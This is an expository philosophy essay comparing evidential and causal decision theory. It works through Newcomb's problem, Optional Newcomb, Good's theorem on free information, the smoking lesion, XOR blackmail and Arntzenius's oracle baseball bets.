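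That restricted version has more trouble with a case from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024). Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. Before he learns the result, he sees a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light is 90% likely to be green if he will go free and 90% likely to be red if he will be tortured. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

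John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are red only because he rigged them, so red is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein put the probability for someone who pays between 50% and 90%. If John thinks he is equally likely to be looking at any of the red lights he might see, it is about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture. Yet the kidnappers torture exactly half of the people who pay and half of those who don't, and the people who pay have less money.

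In this case, agents with the same information do fare better if they pay, provided we count occasions on which someone sees a red light, but paying makes no difference if we count people. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Paying then doesn't lower the probability of torture, so evidentialists who hold that view can refuse to pay the dollar.

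## Why the agent would pay not to look

An agent that follows EDT takes both boxes if it learns that the closed box is full, and also if it learns that the box is empty. If it learns neither, it takes only the closed box and leaves the extra $1,000 behind. It does this even though it knows, before anyone offers it a look, that the box must be either full or empty and that it would take both boxes if it found out which.

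People usually wait for information because they can't tell which choice it will support. This agent already knows what it would do on hearing either answer, so two-boxers ask why it needs to hear one.

### The friend who can see inside

The friend who can see into the closed box through its glass back wants the agent to take both boxes, whatever she sees. Her advice gives an agent that follows EDT no information about the contents, because she would say the same thing either way, so one-boxing keeps its $979,000 advantage. But if she adds "because it's empty" or "because it's full", the advantage disappears and the agent takes both. The agent can therefore safely listen to her advice but should avoid hearing her reasons.

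Following advice without hearing the reasons is often sensible. A patient may take prescribed tablets without hearing the diagnosis, trusting that the doctor knows it and wants the patient to get better. Two-boxers think the agent should trust its friend in the same way, since she knows everything it knows and more, and wants what it wants. She doesn't have to be a causalist to recommend taking both boxes. If she applies EDT's formula to what she can see, the news that the agent takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more than the news that it takes one.

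An evidentialist can reply that the friend's hopes changed when she looked. Before that, she too would have been glad to hear that the agent would one-box, because that would have meant the box was probably full. Her advice now treats the contents as settled, which the agent can't do because its own choice is still evidence about them. The tablets are different, since swallowing them is not a sign of having one illness instead of another. This reply is consistent, but it requires the agent to ignore someone who has all of its information and shares all of its aims.

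### The sure-thing principle

The reasoning behind the friend's advice is what Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If an agent would prefer one act to another on learning that a proposition is true, and would also prefer it on learning that the proposition is false, the agent should prefer that act without learning which. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result.

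EDT appears to violate this principle in Newcomb's problem, but nobody can accept the principle without some restriction. Unrestricted, it implies that a student facing an exam should not study, since she would rather have fun whether she is going to pass or fail.

The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguish three ways in which a state can be independent of an act. The state and the act are logically independent if every combination of the two is possible, probabilistically independent if the act is no evidence about the state, and causally independent if neither influences the other. Logical independence is not enough, since the student could study and still fail. But her studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing, so we can't tell from her case whether the reasoning goes wrong because of the probabilistic dependence or the causal one.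 In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act.

Evidentialists say that the sure-thing principle holds only where the acts are no evidence about the states. EDT does satisfy it there. The news value of an act is an average of its values in the two states, and if both acts give the states the same weights, the act that is better in each state must be better on average. But one-boxing gives a full box a weight of 99%, and two-boxing gives it 1%. A hospital can similarly save a larger share than its rival of both mild and severe cases and still lose more of its patients overall, because it treats most of the severe ones. (A two-boxer will point out that a patient should still go to that hospital.)

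Savage's own theory gives this reply some support. According to Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, it assumes that acts and states are probabilistically independent, although the assumption is not explicit in the formalism. An evidentialist can keep that assumption in Newcomb's problem by choosing different states. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* suggests using whether the prediction is accurate:

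| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The percentages are now the same for both acts. Neither act is better in both columns, so the sure-thing principle doesn't favour either, and the averages are the familiar $990,000 and $11,000. Causalists will object that an agent may not hold these states fixed, because given what is already in the box, the agent makes the prediction right or wrong by choosing.

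Some causalists also think their own restriction is too weak. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing but reject the principle that an agent should never choose an act if another is better in every state that the agent's choice can't influence. Their counterexample has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The agent gets what is in the box whose button it presses, plus $5 if it presses with its right hand. A hostile predictor has put the $100 in the box she expected the agent not to choose. She is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% about left-handed ones.

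Using its right hand pays the agent $5 more, whichever button it presses and wherever the money is. But right-handed presses earn $15 on average, while left-handed presses earn $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use its left hand.

They deny that this helps one-boxers. The boxes and the bonus offer $105 in total to everyone who plays the button game, whereas one-boxers usually face boxes that hold much more money than those two-boxers face. Also, an agent that expects to press the white button with its right hand should think that the $100 is probably in the black box, and that it is about to make the wrong choice. An agent that expects to take both of Newcomb's boxes still knows that taking both will pay more than taking one would have.

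### Certain which option is best

Spencer and Wells therefore base their case for two-boxing on a different principle. The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They argue that an agent should choose the option with the greatest actual value if it can tell which option that is and could still tell after taking its own choice into account.

An agent often can't tell which option is best. In another example, the middle one of three boxes holds $9, and the agent knows that one of the others holds $10 and the other nothing, but not which is which. It should take the $9, even though it is certain that another box holds more. The rational choice differs from the best choice here because the agent doesn't know where the $10 is. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent knows that taking both boxes would pay more than taking one, and exactly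 how much more.

EDT can still favour one-boxing because of the way it estimates actual value. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) defines EDT's score for an option as the actual value the agent expects it to have, given that the agent chooses it. The agent can be certain that two-boxing has $1,000 more actual value than one-boxing and still expect $11,000 given that it two-boxes and $990,000 given that it one-boxes, because the two estimates are based on different suppositions about what is in the box.

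Ahmed defends EDT and Spencer rejects it, but they agree that this is a problem for the theory. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable* (2019), they start from the principle that if options have objective values, an agent that is certain one option has more objective value than any other should always be permitted to choose it. An option's objective value is how good it is regardless of what the agent believes about it. They argue that EDT sometimes forbids that choice.

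Newcomb's problem has the pattern they need. One option always has slightly more value than the other, but choosing it is evidence that neither has much. The claim that objective value is always "Newcombizable" means that it can always be made to fit this pattern, so that the agent is certain which option has the most objective value but EDT prefers another.

Ahmed and Spencer reject two other arguments for their conclusion, one of them based on Newcomb's problem itself. An evidentialist might respond to Newcomb's problem alone by denying that the objective value of an act is what the act would bring about. The generality matters because that reply doesn't help if the pattern arises on any account of objective value.

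They disagree about what follows. One is inclined to deny that options have objective values, and the other is inclined to give up EDT.

It is hard to accept that options have no objective values. People say after an election or an operation that another choice would have been better, and they seem to mean more than that it would have looked better on the evidence. The denial also matters for ethics, as Schwarz shows in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*. Objective consequentialism is the view that people ought to do whatever would lead to the best outcome, given all the facts, known and unknown. Schwarz imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain amounts of moral value instead of dollars, and the agent cares about exactly what is good according to this view. She knows that she ought to take both boxes, because that would lead to more good whatever is in the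 closed one. But according to EDT, taking both would be irrational for her.

Schwarz grants that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. The argument also counts against every other theory that recommends one-boxing, so it isn't an objection to news value in particular.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose its best option. But stated in terms of knowledge, the platitude may be too strong even for CDT. Someone can know, in the everyday sense, that a short cut is the best way home and still allow a tiny chance that a bridge on the way is about to collapse. CDT takes that chance into account and may recommend the longer road. Ahmed and Spencer avoid this difficulty by requiring certainty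 instead of knowledge.

Their principle also helps causalists who want to extend Guaranteed Payoffs to closed boxes, since it requires the agent to be certain only about which option is best, not about what each one pays.

### Paying to keep the contents hidden

The agent would also pay to avoid this reversal. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb case, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless it pays them $1. The agent then chooses between one box and two as usual. The predictor has forecast both decisions and has filled the box only if she expects the agent to one-box.

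An agent that follows EDT, and knows it will go on doing so, can predict its own later choice. If it pays not to look, it won't know what is in the opaque box and will take only that box. With a 99% accurate predictor, its expected payoff is then $990,000 minus the fee. If it doesn't pay, it will see the contents and take both boxes. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so the expected payoff is only $11,000.

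The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. This equals one-boxing's advantage when nobody offers a look, because the agent would lose that advantage by looking. Even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, the agent would pay up to $199,000.

If the experimenters returned with the same threat after being paid once, the agent would again be willing to pay up to $979,000. A series of demands it had not foreseen could therefore cost it more than the boxes could hold.

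Still, paying $1 makes sense from the agent's point of view. On average, agents that pay and then one-box leave with $989,999, while those that look and take both boxes leave with $11,000. The agent is protecting itself from a choice it would make after looking and now hopes not to make. It would rather commit to one-boxing and then look for free, but the problem doesn't offer that option.

### Why free information usually helps

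Refusing free information looks foolish because, according to a theorem, having it can't hurt. For example, when the walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella and the chance of rain is 60%, taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If a free, perfect forecast predicts rain, the walker will take the umbrella and get 5. If it predicts dry weather, the walker will leave the umbrella at home and get 10. Before hearing the forecast, the walker can therefore expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 without a forecast.

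In general, let *e* stand for each thing the agent might learn. Then:

Value of choosing now = the largest, over acts A, of the sum of P(*e*) × U(A given *e*)

Value of learning first = the sum of P(*e*) × the largest, over acts A, of U(A given *e*)

An agent that chooses now has to pick the same act for every possible *e*, while an agent that learns *e* first can pick the best act for each one, even if that is the same act every time. The average of those best scores therefore can't be lower than the best average score of any single act, and it is higher if the information might change the agent's mind for the better.

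The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Savage had already proved a version of it, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published.

Skyrms lists what the proof assumes. The observation must not change the thing observed. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also expect to learn properly from the evidence and then choose the best act. Someone who expected to do the opposite of what the evidence supported would be better off without it.

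The proof also uses the same P(*e*) in both lines. That is reasonable for the forecast, since consulting it doesn't make rain more likely or indicate that rain is coming. In Optional Newcomb, an agent that follows EDT can't use the same probabilities for looking and not looking, because the probability of a full box is 99% given that the agent declines to look and one-boxes, and 1% given that the agent looks.

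*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows what goes wrong if the agent ignores the evidence that looking gives about the box's contents. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will refuse to look and will take one box. It is then nearly certain that the box is full. If it used that probability to work out what looking is worth, it would expect to see a million, take both boxes, and get nearly $1,001,000. But agents that look and then take both boxes hardly ever find a million. The theorem would favor looking only because the calculation leaves out this evidence.

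Skyrms also concludes that EDT can recommend against applying Jeffrey's ratifiability test, which was supposed to repair EDT. An agent that applies the test has to take into account that it is about to one-box. In doing so it acquires information, and an agent that follows EDT may expect to lose by acquiring it.

### When causal decision theory refuses to look

An agent that follows CDT would not pay the $1 in Optional Newcomb. It takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so the information doesn't change what it does. Skyrms argues more generally that Good's theorem holds for CDT.

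*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which CDT recommends not looking out of a window. The agent has to choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

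If the agent doesn't look out of the window, it will take the white box, which CDT values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this, and will take the black box. But CDT holds the probabilities of the predictions at 50% when it scores the decision to look, so the black box is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that follows CDT would therefore pay up to 50 cents to avoid learning the weather, which has nothing to do with the boxes.

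The problem arises because the act of looking is evidence about something the agent can't affect. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calls such acts symptomatic, and credits Patrick Maher's 1990 work with the point that CDT can forbid them. When looking is not symptomatic, an agent who follows CDT never loses by getting free information. This result covers most cases of looking something up, but it is narrower than Skyrms's claim.

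In another kind of case, the reason not to look doesn't depend on looking being a symptom of anything. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would choose if it had no reason to prefer either. Someone else then offers the agent a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. An agent that ignores the note and follows its inclination can expect to get the dollar, but an agent that reads it will follow it and get 90 cents on average. This counts against CDT only if the agent values its uninformed choice by what it expects to end up with. If it values each box separately, at 50 cents, it will want to read the note.

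Dziurosz-Serafinowicz finds that one version of the ratifiability test does better than plain CDT. This rule forbids any act that fails the test when acts are scored by CDT. He shows that, under plausible assumptions, it never forbids getting free evidence when the only alternative is to do without it. The window illustrates why. If the agent looks, the predictor probably expected it to, so the dollar is probably in the black box, and looking will lead the agent to that box. Looking therefore passes the test. Not looking also passes, so the agent may do either. In some other decisions, however, no act passes, so the rule forbids every option.

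Refusing free information is therefore not a mistake unique to evidentialists. In both the window case and Optional Newcomb, the agent expects information to lead it to a choice that, by its present beliefs, it would rather not make. The case against EDT rests on how much its agent would pay and what it would pay for. The agent at the window would give up 50 cents, while the agent in Optional Newcomb would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid learning the fact that matters most to its choice.

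### Lewis's ostrich

In 1981, David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news" and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". In the popular story, an ostrich buries its head to escape a lion, which makes it less upset but no safer.

Optional Newcomb supports Lewis's objection less well than it might seem to, even though the agent pays to stay ignorant. The agent pays because looking could lead it to take both boxes, not because ignorance is comforting. If it knew that it would one-box whatever it saw, it would be willing to look. Agents that pay also end up with far more money than those that look and take both boxes, whereas someone who merely hides from bad news is no better off for it.

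Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT, but they concede that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because too many people think one-boxing is correct and some theories recommend it for reasons unrelated to news. Functional decision theory treats the prediction as depending on the agent's way of deciding, which the predictor has in some sense copied. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends whatever the agent would, at the start of its life, have wanted to bind itself to do. If managing the news is a real mistake, there should be a case in which EDT makes it and these theories do not.

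Ahmed's answer, in his 2021 book on EDT, is that "ostrich-like" can mean several things. In some senses every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. As Isaacs and Levinstein report it, he prefers a definition under which an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. The agent scores the news that it takes the pill with the beliefs it has now, and by those beliefs swallowing a pill is no evidence that the closed box is full or that the lion has gone away. (It might still take the pill if it valued feeling cheerful, but so would an agent that followed CDT.)

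Isaacs and Levinstein agree with all of this and don't dispute the word. They object that EDT's advice in their Torture case is bad because it is based on the wrong kind of news.

### Paying to spoil a signal

In the Torture case, a prisoner named John sees a coloured light in each of two rounds and forgets each round afterwards. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. If he never pays, a red light means that the probability of torture is 90%. If he always pays, a red light leaves two possibilities. Both lights may be red, in which case only the first is evidence about torture and the probability is still 90%. Or the first may have been green and the second red, in which case the two lights are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and the probability is 50%. John doesn't know which situation he is in, so if he always pays, his probability of torture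 on seeing red is between 50% and 90%.

On the rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and the probability is about 84% whether or not he pays. Evidentialists could use this view to avoid the objection, but not in Isaacs and Levinstein's second version of the case, where a second fair coin decides which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John can't have the same experience twice, so it no longer matters how he treats repeated experiences.

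Suppose John sees a dim red light and treats bright and dim red lights alike. We can get the probabilities by counting prisoners. Suppose 2,000 prisoners would pay on seeing red and 2,000 would not, and 1,000 in each group face torture.

| | Facing torture and see a dim red light | Going free and see a dim red light | Probability of torture given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |
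| Would pay | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying makes 45 more of the prisoners who will be tortured see a dim red light, and 45 more of those who will go free. Among prisoners who don't pay, most who see a dim red light will be tortured, so adding 45 of each raises the proportion who will go free and makes the light weaker evidence of torture. The kidnappers still torture 1,000 of the prisoners who pay and 1,000 of those who don't.

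EDT recommends paying because John has already seen the light, and the news that he pays lowers the probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points. Even if he pays twice, that is worth it if he would give more than about $60 to avoid torture. The second version is also a bigger problem for evidentialists who compare only people with the same information. Among prisoners who have seen a dim red light, those who pay fare better, even if we count each prisoner only once.

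The dollar John pays now can't make the light he has just seen less reliable; it can only affect a later one. His paying now is good news because it indicates that he would also have paid in an earlier round, in which case the present light may be red only because he rigged it. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends them false alarms. Nobody should pay the fee, and EDT doesn't recommend paying it. But someone who has just had a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid for false alarms in the past, and John in effect pays a dollar for news of that kind.

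They think this is worse for EDT than Optional Newcomb because John has no later decision that the rigged light could affect. The agent who pays to keep the box closed at least avoids a choice that it expects to cost it a fortune. CDT and functional decision theory both recommend that John keep the dollar, since neither his act nor his way of deciding affects the coin. Before he saw any light, EDT would have recommended this too, because the probability of torture was 50% whether or not he was going to pay, so keeping the dollar was better news.

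The case also works without a strange predictor, because it needs only John's belief about his own behaviour. The memory loss isn't essential either. For readers who think forgetting is a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin, with both certain that they will make the same choice.

For John to pay under EDT, he must treat his choice in one round as evidence about his choice in the other, though the evidence need not be conclusive. If he thought that paying now was no evidence about what he did or would do in the other round, paying would give him no evidence about whether he had rigged the light in front of him, and he would keep his dollar.

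## When other evidence makes the act uninformative, and when it does not

John would keep his dollar if he already knew what he had done in the other round. In other cases that seem to count against EDT, the agent would also choose well if they knew a little more about themselves. The smoking lesion is the standard example.

### The smoking lesion

Suppose an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The case comes from Skyrms, and Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. The agent can't observe the lesion or do anything about it. It should smoke, because it would enjoy smoking and wouldn't be protected by abstaining. But most smokers in this world have the lesion, which makes "I smoke" terrible news. EDT therefore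 seems to recommend abstaining, which gives up the $1,000 without preventing cancer.

Philosophers call the usual reply the tickle defence. The lesion must get people to smoke somehow, perhaps by giving them a craving, which they might feel as a sort of tickle. An agent that notices the craving already has the bad news about the lesion, so its choice whether to smoke gives it no further evidence of the lesion.

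In a hypothetical population of 2,000 people, half have the lesion. Of the 1,000 who have it, 900 have a craving, compared with 100 of the 1,000 who don't. People with a craving smoke 80% of the time, whether or not the lesion caused it, and people without one smoke 20% of the time. The table shows how likely someone is to have the lesion.

| | Smokes | Does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74% | 26% |
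| People with a craving | 90% | 90% |
| People without a craving | 10% | 10% |

Smoking is strong evidence of the lesion in the top row but no evidence in the other two, because the craving screens off smoking from the lesion. An agent that knew only the top row would value smoking at $265,800 and abstaining at $735,200. If it notices a craving, the values become $109,000 for smoking and $108,000 for abstaining. Both values fall because the craving is bad news, but EDT now recommends smoking.

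*Can you control the past?* gives a more ordinary example, taken from Ahmed. Someone wakes up without knowing the time because every clock in the house is broken, and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already. But many of them run because they know they are late, while this person would be running because they don't know the time. Once this person takes their own reasons into account, running is no further sign that they are late.

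### What the agent has to notice

A craving is easy to notice, but the lesion might work in a way that the agent can't detect. Ahmed says the tickle defence assumes that the agent is aware of every input to its decision. *Can you control the past?* describes a lesion that makes the agent value smoking more, where the agent acts on its values without knowing what they are. That agent has no sign of the lesion before it acts, and if it follows EDT, it abstains. The essay quotes Christiano's response that any decision procedure can go wrong if the agent doesn't know a critical fact. That is true, but an agent that follows CDT doesn't know the fact either, and it smokes.

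The agent must notice almost all of the lesion's influence before EDT recommends smoking. Having the lesion lowers the chance of escaping cancer by 98 percentage points, which costs the agent $980,000 in expectation, while smoking is worth only $1,000. EDT therefore recommends smoking only if the act would raise the probability of a lesion by less than about 0.1 percentage points. An agent that understands its motives fairly well, but suspects that smoking would reveal a little more about them, still abstains.

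Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own mind, but he objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, answers with Paul Horwich's point that an act can be correct given the agent's beliefs even when those beliefs are irrational. On this view, a smoker who misjudges what smoking reveals needs better beliefs and can keep the same decision theory.

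This is a good answer when the smoker has made a mistake. But people can be ignorant of their motives without making a mistake. If nobody can feel what the lesion is doing, the belief that smoking indicates a lesion may fit the evidence.

### Whether the defence also recommends two boxes

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has evidence that makes its act uninformative about a hidden cause. He assumed that when an act is a symptom of such a cause, the cause influences a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the cause from its act. Eells called a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle" (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*).

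If this argument works for the lesion, it seems to work for the closed box too. The predictor must have based her forecast on some feature of the agent. If that feature affects the choice only through beliefs and desires that the agent knows about, one-boxing is no further evidence that the box is full, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of EDT that recommends smoking also recommends two-boxing. Eells was content with this, since he wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but evidentialists who want to one-box can't use his defence in this general form.

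Skyrms doubted that an agent could reason its way to this conclusion. In his model, which Huttegger describes, the agent leans towards whichever act currently has the higher news value, and the surer it becomes of what it will do, the less evidence its act gives about the box. An undecided agent leans towards one-boxing, which is much better news. As it becomes surer that it will one-box, the probabilities of a full box given each act move closer together. When they differ by only 0.1 percentage points, the acts have the same news value and the agent stops. If the difference is 98 points when the agent is undecided, and shrinks in proportion to the product of the two acts' probabilities, the agent stops when it is about 99.97% sure that it will one-box, still troubled by what Skyrms called "those nagging Eellsian doubts". It ends up two-boxing only if it was nearly certain of doing so at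 the start.

Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking just because the scores are equal. Its act is still correlated with what is in the box, so it still has something to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, self-examination keeps reducing the correlation even then, and the agent always becomes certain that it will take both boxes. But the model assumes that the correlation will eventually disappear, and Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree for agents who expect not to be fully effective.

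Whether the correlation should disappear depends on how the predictor works. *Can you control the past?* imagines a player who practises Newcomb's problem with play money, trying last-minute changes of mind, complicated chains of reasoning and even hallucinogens. The predictor is right every time. After enough practice, even a player who could list all their motives would have good reason to expect a full box if they one-boxed, so Eells's assumption looks wrong for a predictor like this.

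Price offers a way to justify both smoking and one-boxing. He asks what would happen if a random device assigned people their acts. People assigned not to smoke would have the cancer gene (his version of the lesion) as often as everyone else, so abstaining would not be good news for them. But if the predictor is something like a seer, who foresees even random choices, people assigned to one-box would still find the million. Price thinks an agent deciding freely should treat its own act the same way and ignore any correlation that random assignment would break. It should therefore smoke, and should one-box if the predictor is good enough. He concedes that a more realistic predictor would forecast a random device badly, in which case the agent should take both boxes.

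Causalists may think that Price has reintroduced causation, since random assignment is how medical researchers find out whether a drug works. Price would partly agree, because he suggests that "A causes B" means, roughly, that an agent deciding whether to bring about A should treat A as evidence for B. On that understanding of causation, choosing one box does cause the million to be there, and EDT and CDT agree.

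### XOR blackmail

The craving removes the news from smoking. Other information can put news into an act that had none before, as it does in a problem called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.)

A blackmailer who never lies has found out whether the agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He can also predict perfectly what the agent would do if it received a letter from him. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. He explains all this in the letter. Paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

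Suppose the agent receives the letter. If it pays, the house has no termites, so the news that it pays is worth −$1,000. If it refuses, the house has termites, and the news is worth −$1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, and it would do so even if the blackmailer's predictions were imperfect. If 1% of houses have termites and he is 99% accurate about what the agent would do, then after the letter arrives, the probability of termites is 50% if the agent refuses and about 0.01% if it pays.

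With a perfect predictor and the same 1% of infested houses, 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse fare as follows:

| | Termites, letter | Termites, no letter | No termites, letter | No termites, no letter | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 0 | 10 | 990 | 0 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | 10 | 0 | 0 | 990 | $10,000 |

Ten houses in each group have termites. Being willing to pay changes only which owners get the letter, and it costs the payers an extra $990 on average. Before the letter arrives, the agent's willingness to pay is no evidence about termites, and the agent would be glad to learn that it was going to refuse. Once the letter arrives, willingness to pay is evidence that the house has no termites. An evidentialist can correctly say that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay do much better. But the refusers who receive it are exactly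 the ones with termites, and payers with termites suffer the same loss without getting a letter.

Self-knowledge could help here, as it did with the lesion, if the blackmailer bases his forecast on motives that the agent knows about. An agent that knows it is the paying kind would conclude from the letter that it has no termites, and one that knows it is the refusing kind would conclude that it has them. Either way, paying would gain it nothing, so refusing is better by $1,000. But this is Eells's argument again, and by the same reasoning the agent should take both of Newcomb's boxes. An evidentialist who thinks the predictor can detect more than introspection reveals has a reason to one-box, and the same reason to pay the blackmailer.

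### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In Frank Arntzenius's baseball bets, an oracle connects the agent's act to something it cannot affect. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. The agent has to bet on one of the teams before every game, and these are its payoffs:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Backs the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

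Backing the Yankees earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, and backing the Red Sox earns 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7.

Before each bet, an infallible oracle tells the agent whether it will win. If the oracle predicts a win, betting on the Yankees is certain to pay 1 and betting on the Red Sox is certain to pay 2. If the oracle predicts a loss, the payoffs are −2 and −1. Betting on the Red Sox is better news by 1 in both cases, so EDT recommends it every time, and the agent averages −0.7. Someone who avoided hearing the oracle and always bet on the Yankees would average +0.7.

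CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do. Suppose that before the oracle spoke, the agent thought it was equally likely to back either team, regardless of which would win. Either message then leaves the Yankees 90% likely to win, so CDT recommends backing them. But if the agent hears that it will win its bet and still thinks it is equally likely to back either team, it must give the Yankees only a 50% chance of winning, and CDT recommends the Red Sox.

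Ahmed and Price's complaint that Arntzenius averages over the wrong acts is easier to assess once we separate the people who hear each message:

| | Hear that they will win | Hear that they will lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who always back the Yankees | 900, who get +1 | 100, who get −2 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 who always back the Red Sox | 100, who get +2 | 900, who get −1 | −0.7 |

In either of the middle columns, the Red Sox backers do better by 1. If we compare only people with the same information, as Ahmed and Price want to, EDT gives the right advice. The Yankees backers do better overall because far more of them hear good news.

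Evidentialists use the same defence for the transparent boxes, but it is weaker here. Everyone bets on the same games at the same odds, so the Yankees backers have no better opportunities. The Red Sox backers hear bad news more often only because they keep backing a team that usually loses.

EDT is easier to defend for a single bet. If the oracle tells the agent that it will win its bet, and the agent backs the Red Sox, it can be sure that the Red Sox will win. So given the oracle's report, the bet is good evidence about the result, even though it has no effect on the players. *Can you control the past?* argues that agents can in some sense control events they don't cause, and an agent that has just heard it will win its bet might well feel that it can choose the winner of the game.

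Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, thinks this feeling is an illusion. In his example, a child and their sister each have a Christmas present. One present contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. The child has a reindeer sticker to put on one of the presents, and an oracle says that the present they choose will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on their own present would be excellent news, so EDT recommends it, but the sticker does not change what is inside. According to Gallow, the child controls only what they have reason to believe, and mistakes this for control over who gets the toy.

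He suggests considering the choice from the viewpoint of an onlooker who can see inside the presents. Suppose the toy is worth $100 to the child, who must pay $90 to put the sticker on their own present but can put it on their sister's for free. EDT says to pay, but the onlooker can see that the $90 buys only a sticker. An evidentialist who was unmoved by the friend looking through the back of Newcomb's box will probably be unmoved by this onlooker too. But in the baseball case, an onlooker who knows that the Yankees will win also wants the agent to bet on them, whatever the oracle has said, and the onlooker knows this in nine games out of ten.

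### When to use news from the future

Gallow calls information about a future event foreknowledge if the event caused it, as when a time traveller brings back a result. Lewis found such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and had no firm view about them. The agent should obviously use foreknowledge some of the time. Suppose someone offers it a $50 ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle has seen the coin land tails. It shouldn't buy the ticket, and EDT agrees, since buying is worth −$50. Some versions of CDT wrongly value buying it at $25, because they use the coin's objective chance of 50%, which arguably hasn't changed. To avoid this, Gallow holds fixed any fact that the choice doesn't affect, including facts about the future.

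In one of Price's cases, the information concerns the agent's own bets. A bet on heads pays $100 and a bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but a reliable supernatural informant says that it lands tails on 99% of the occasions when the agent bets. Price thinks the agent should bet on tails, which is worth $49.50, compared with $1 for heads. Lewis's view of evidence seems to support this when the agent has to bet. But if the agent can also decline, the 99% figure is conditional on its betting, and Lewis's version of CDT apparently uses the 50% chance again and recommends heads. It would be strange if the chance to turn down a free bet changed which bet was better. A causalist could reply that an agent that is sure it will bet should also be nearly sure of tails, but the example shows that it would be foolish to ignore the informant.

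Price also limits what a deliberating agent can take itself to know. If the agent knew some fact that was supposed to match its choice, it could choose so as to break the match, which philosophers call "bilking" the prediction. He concludes that a deliberating agent can't treat its act as correlated with anything it could find out beforehand. This doesn't clearly rule out the baseball oracle, because an agent told that it will win its bet doesn't know which team will lose, so it can't deliberately back that team. His test of random assignment doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on when people are assigned to teams. The Red Sox backers would earn more if a device assigned people after they heard that they would win, but the Yankees backers would earn more if it assigned them before the oracle spoke.

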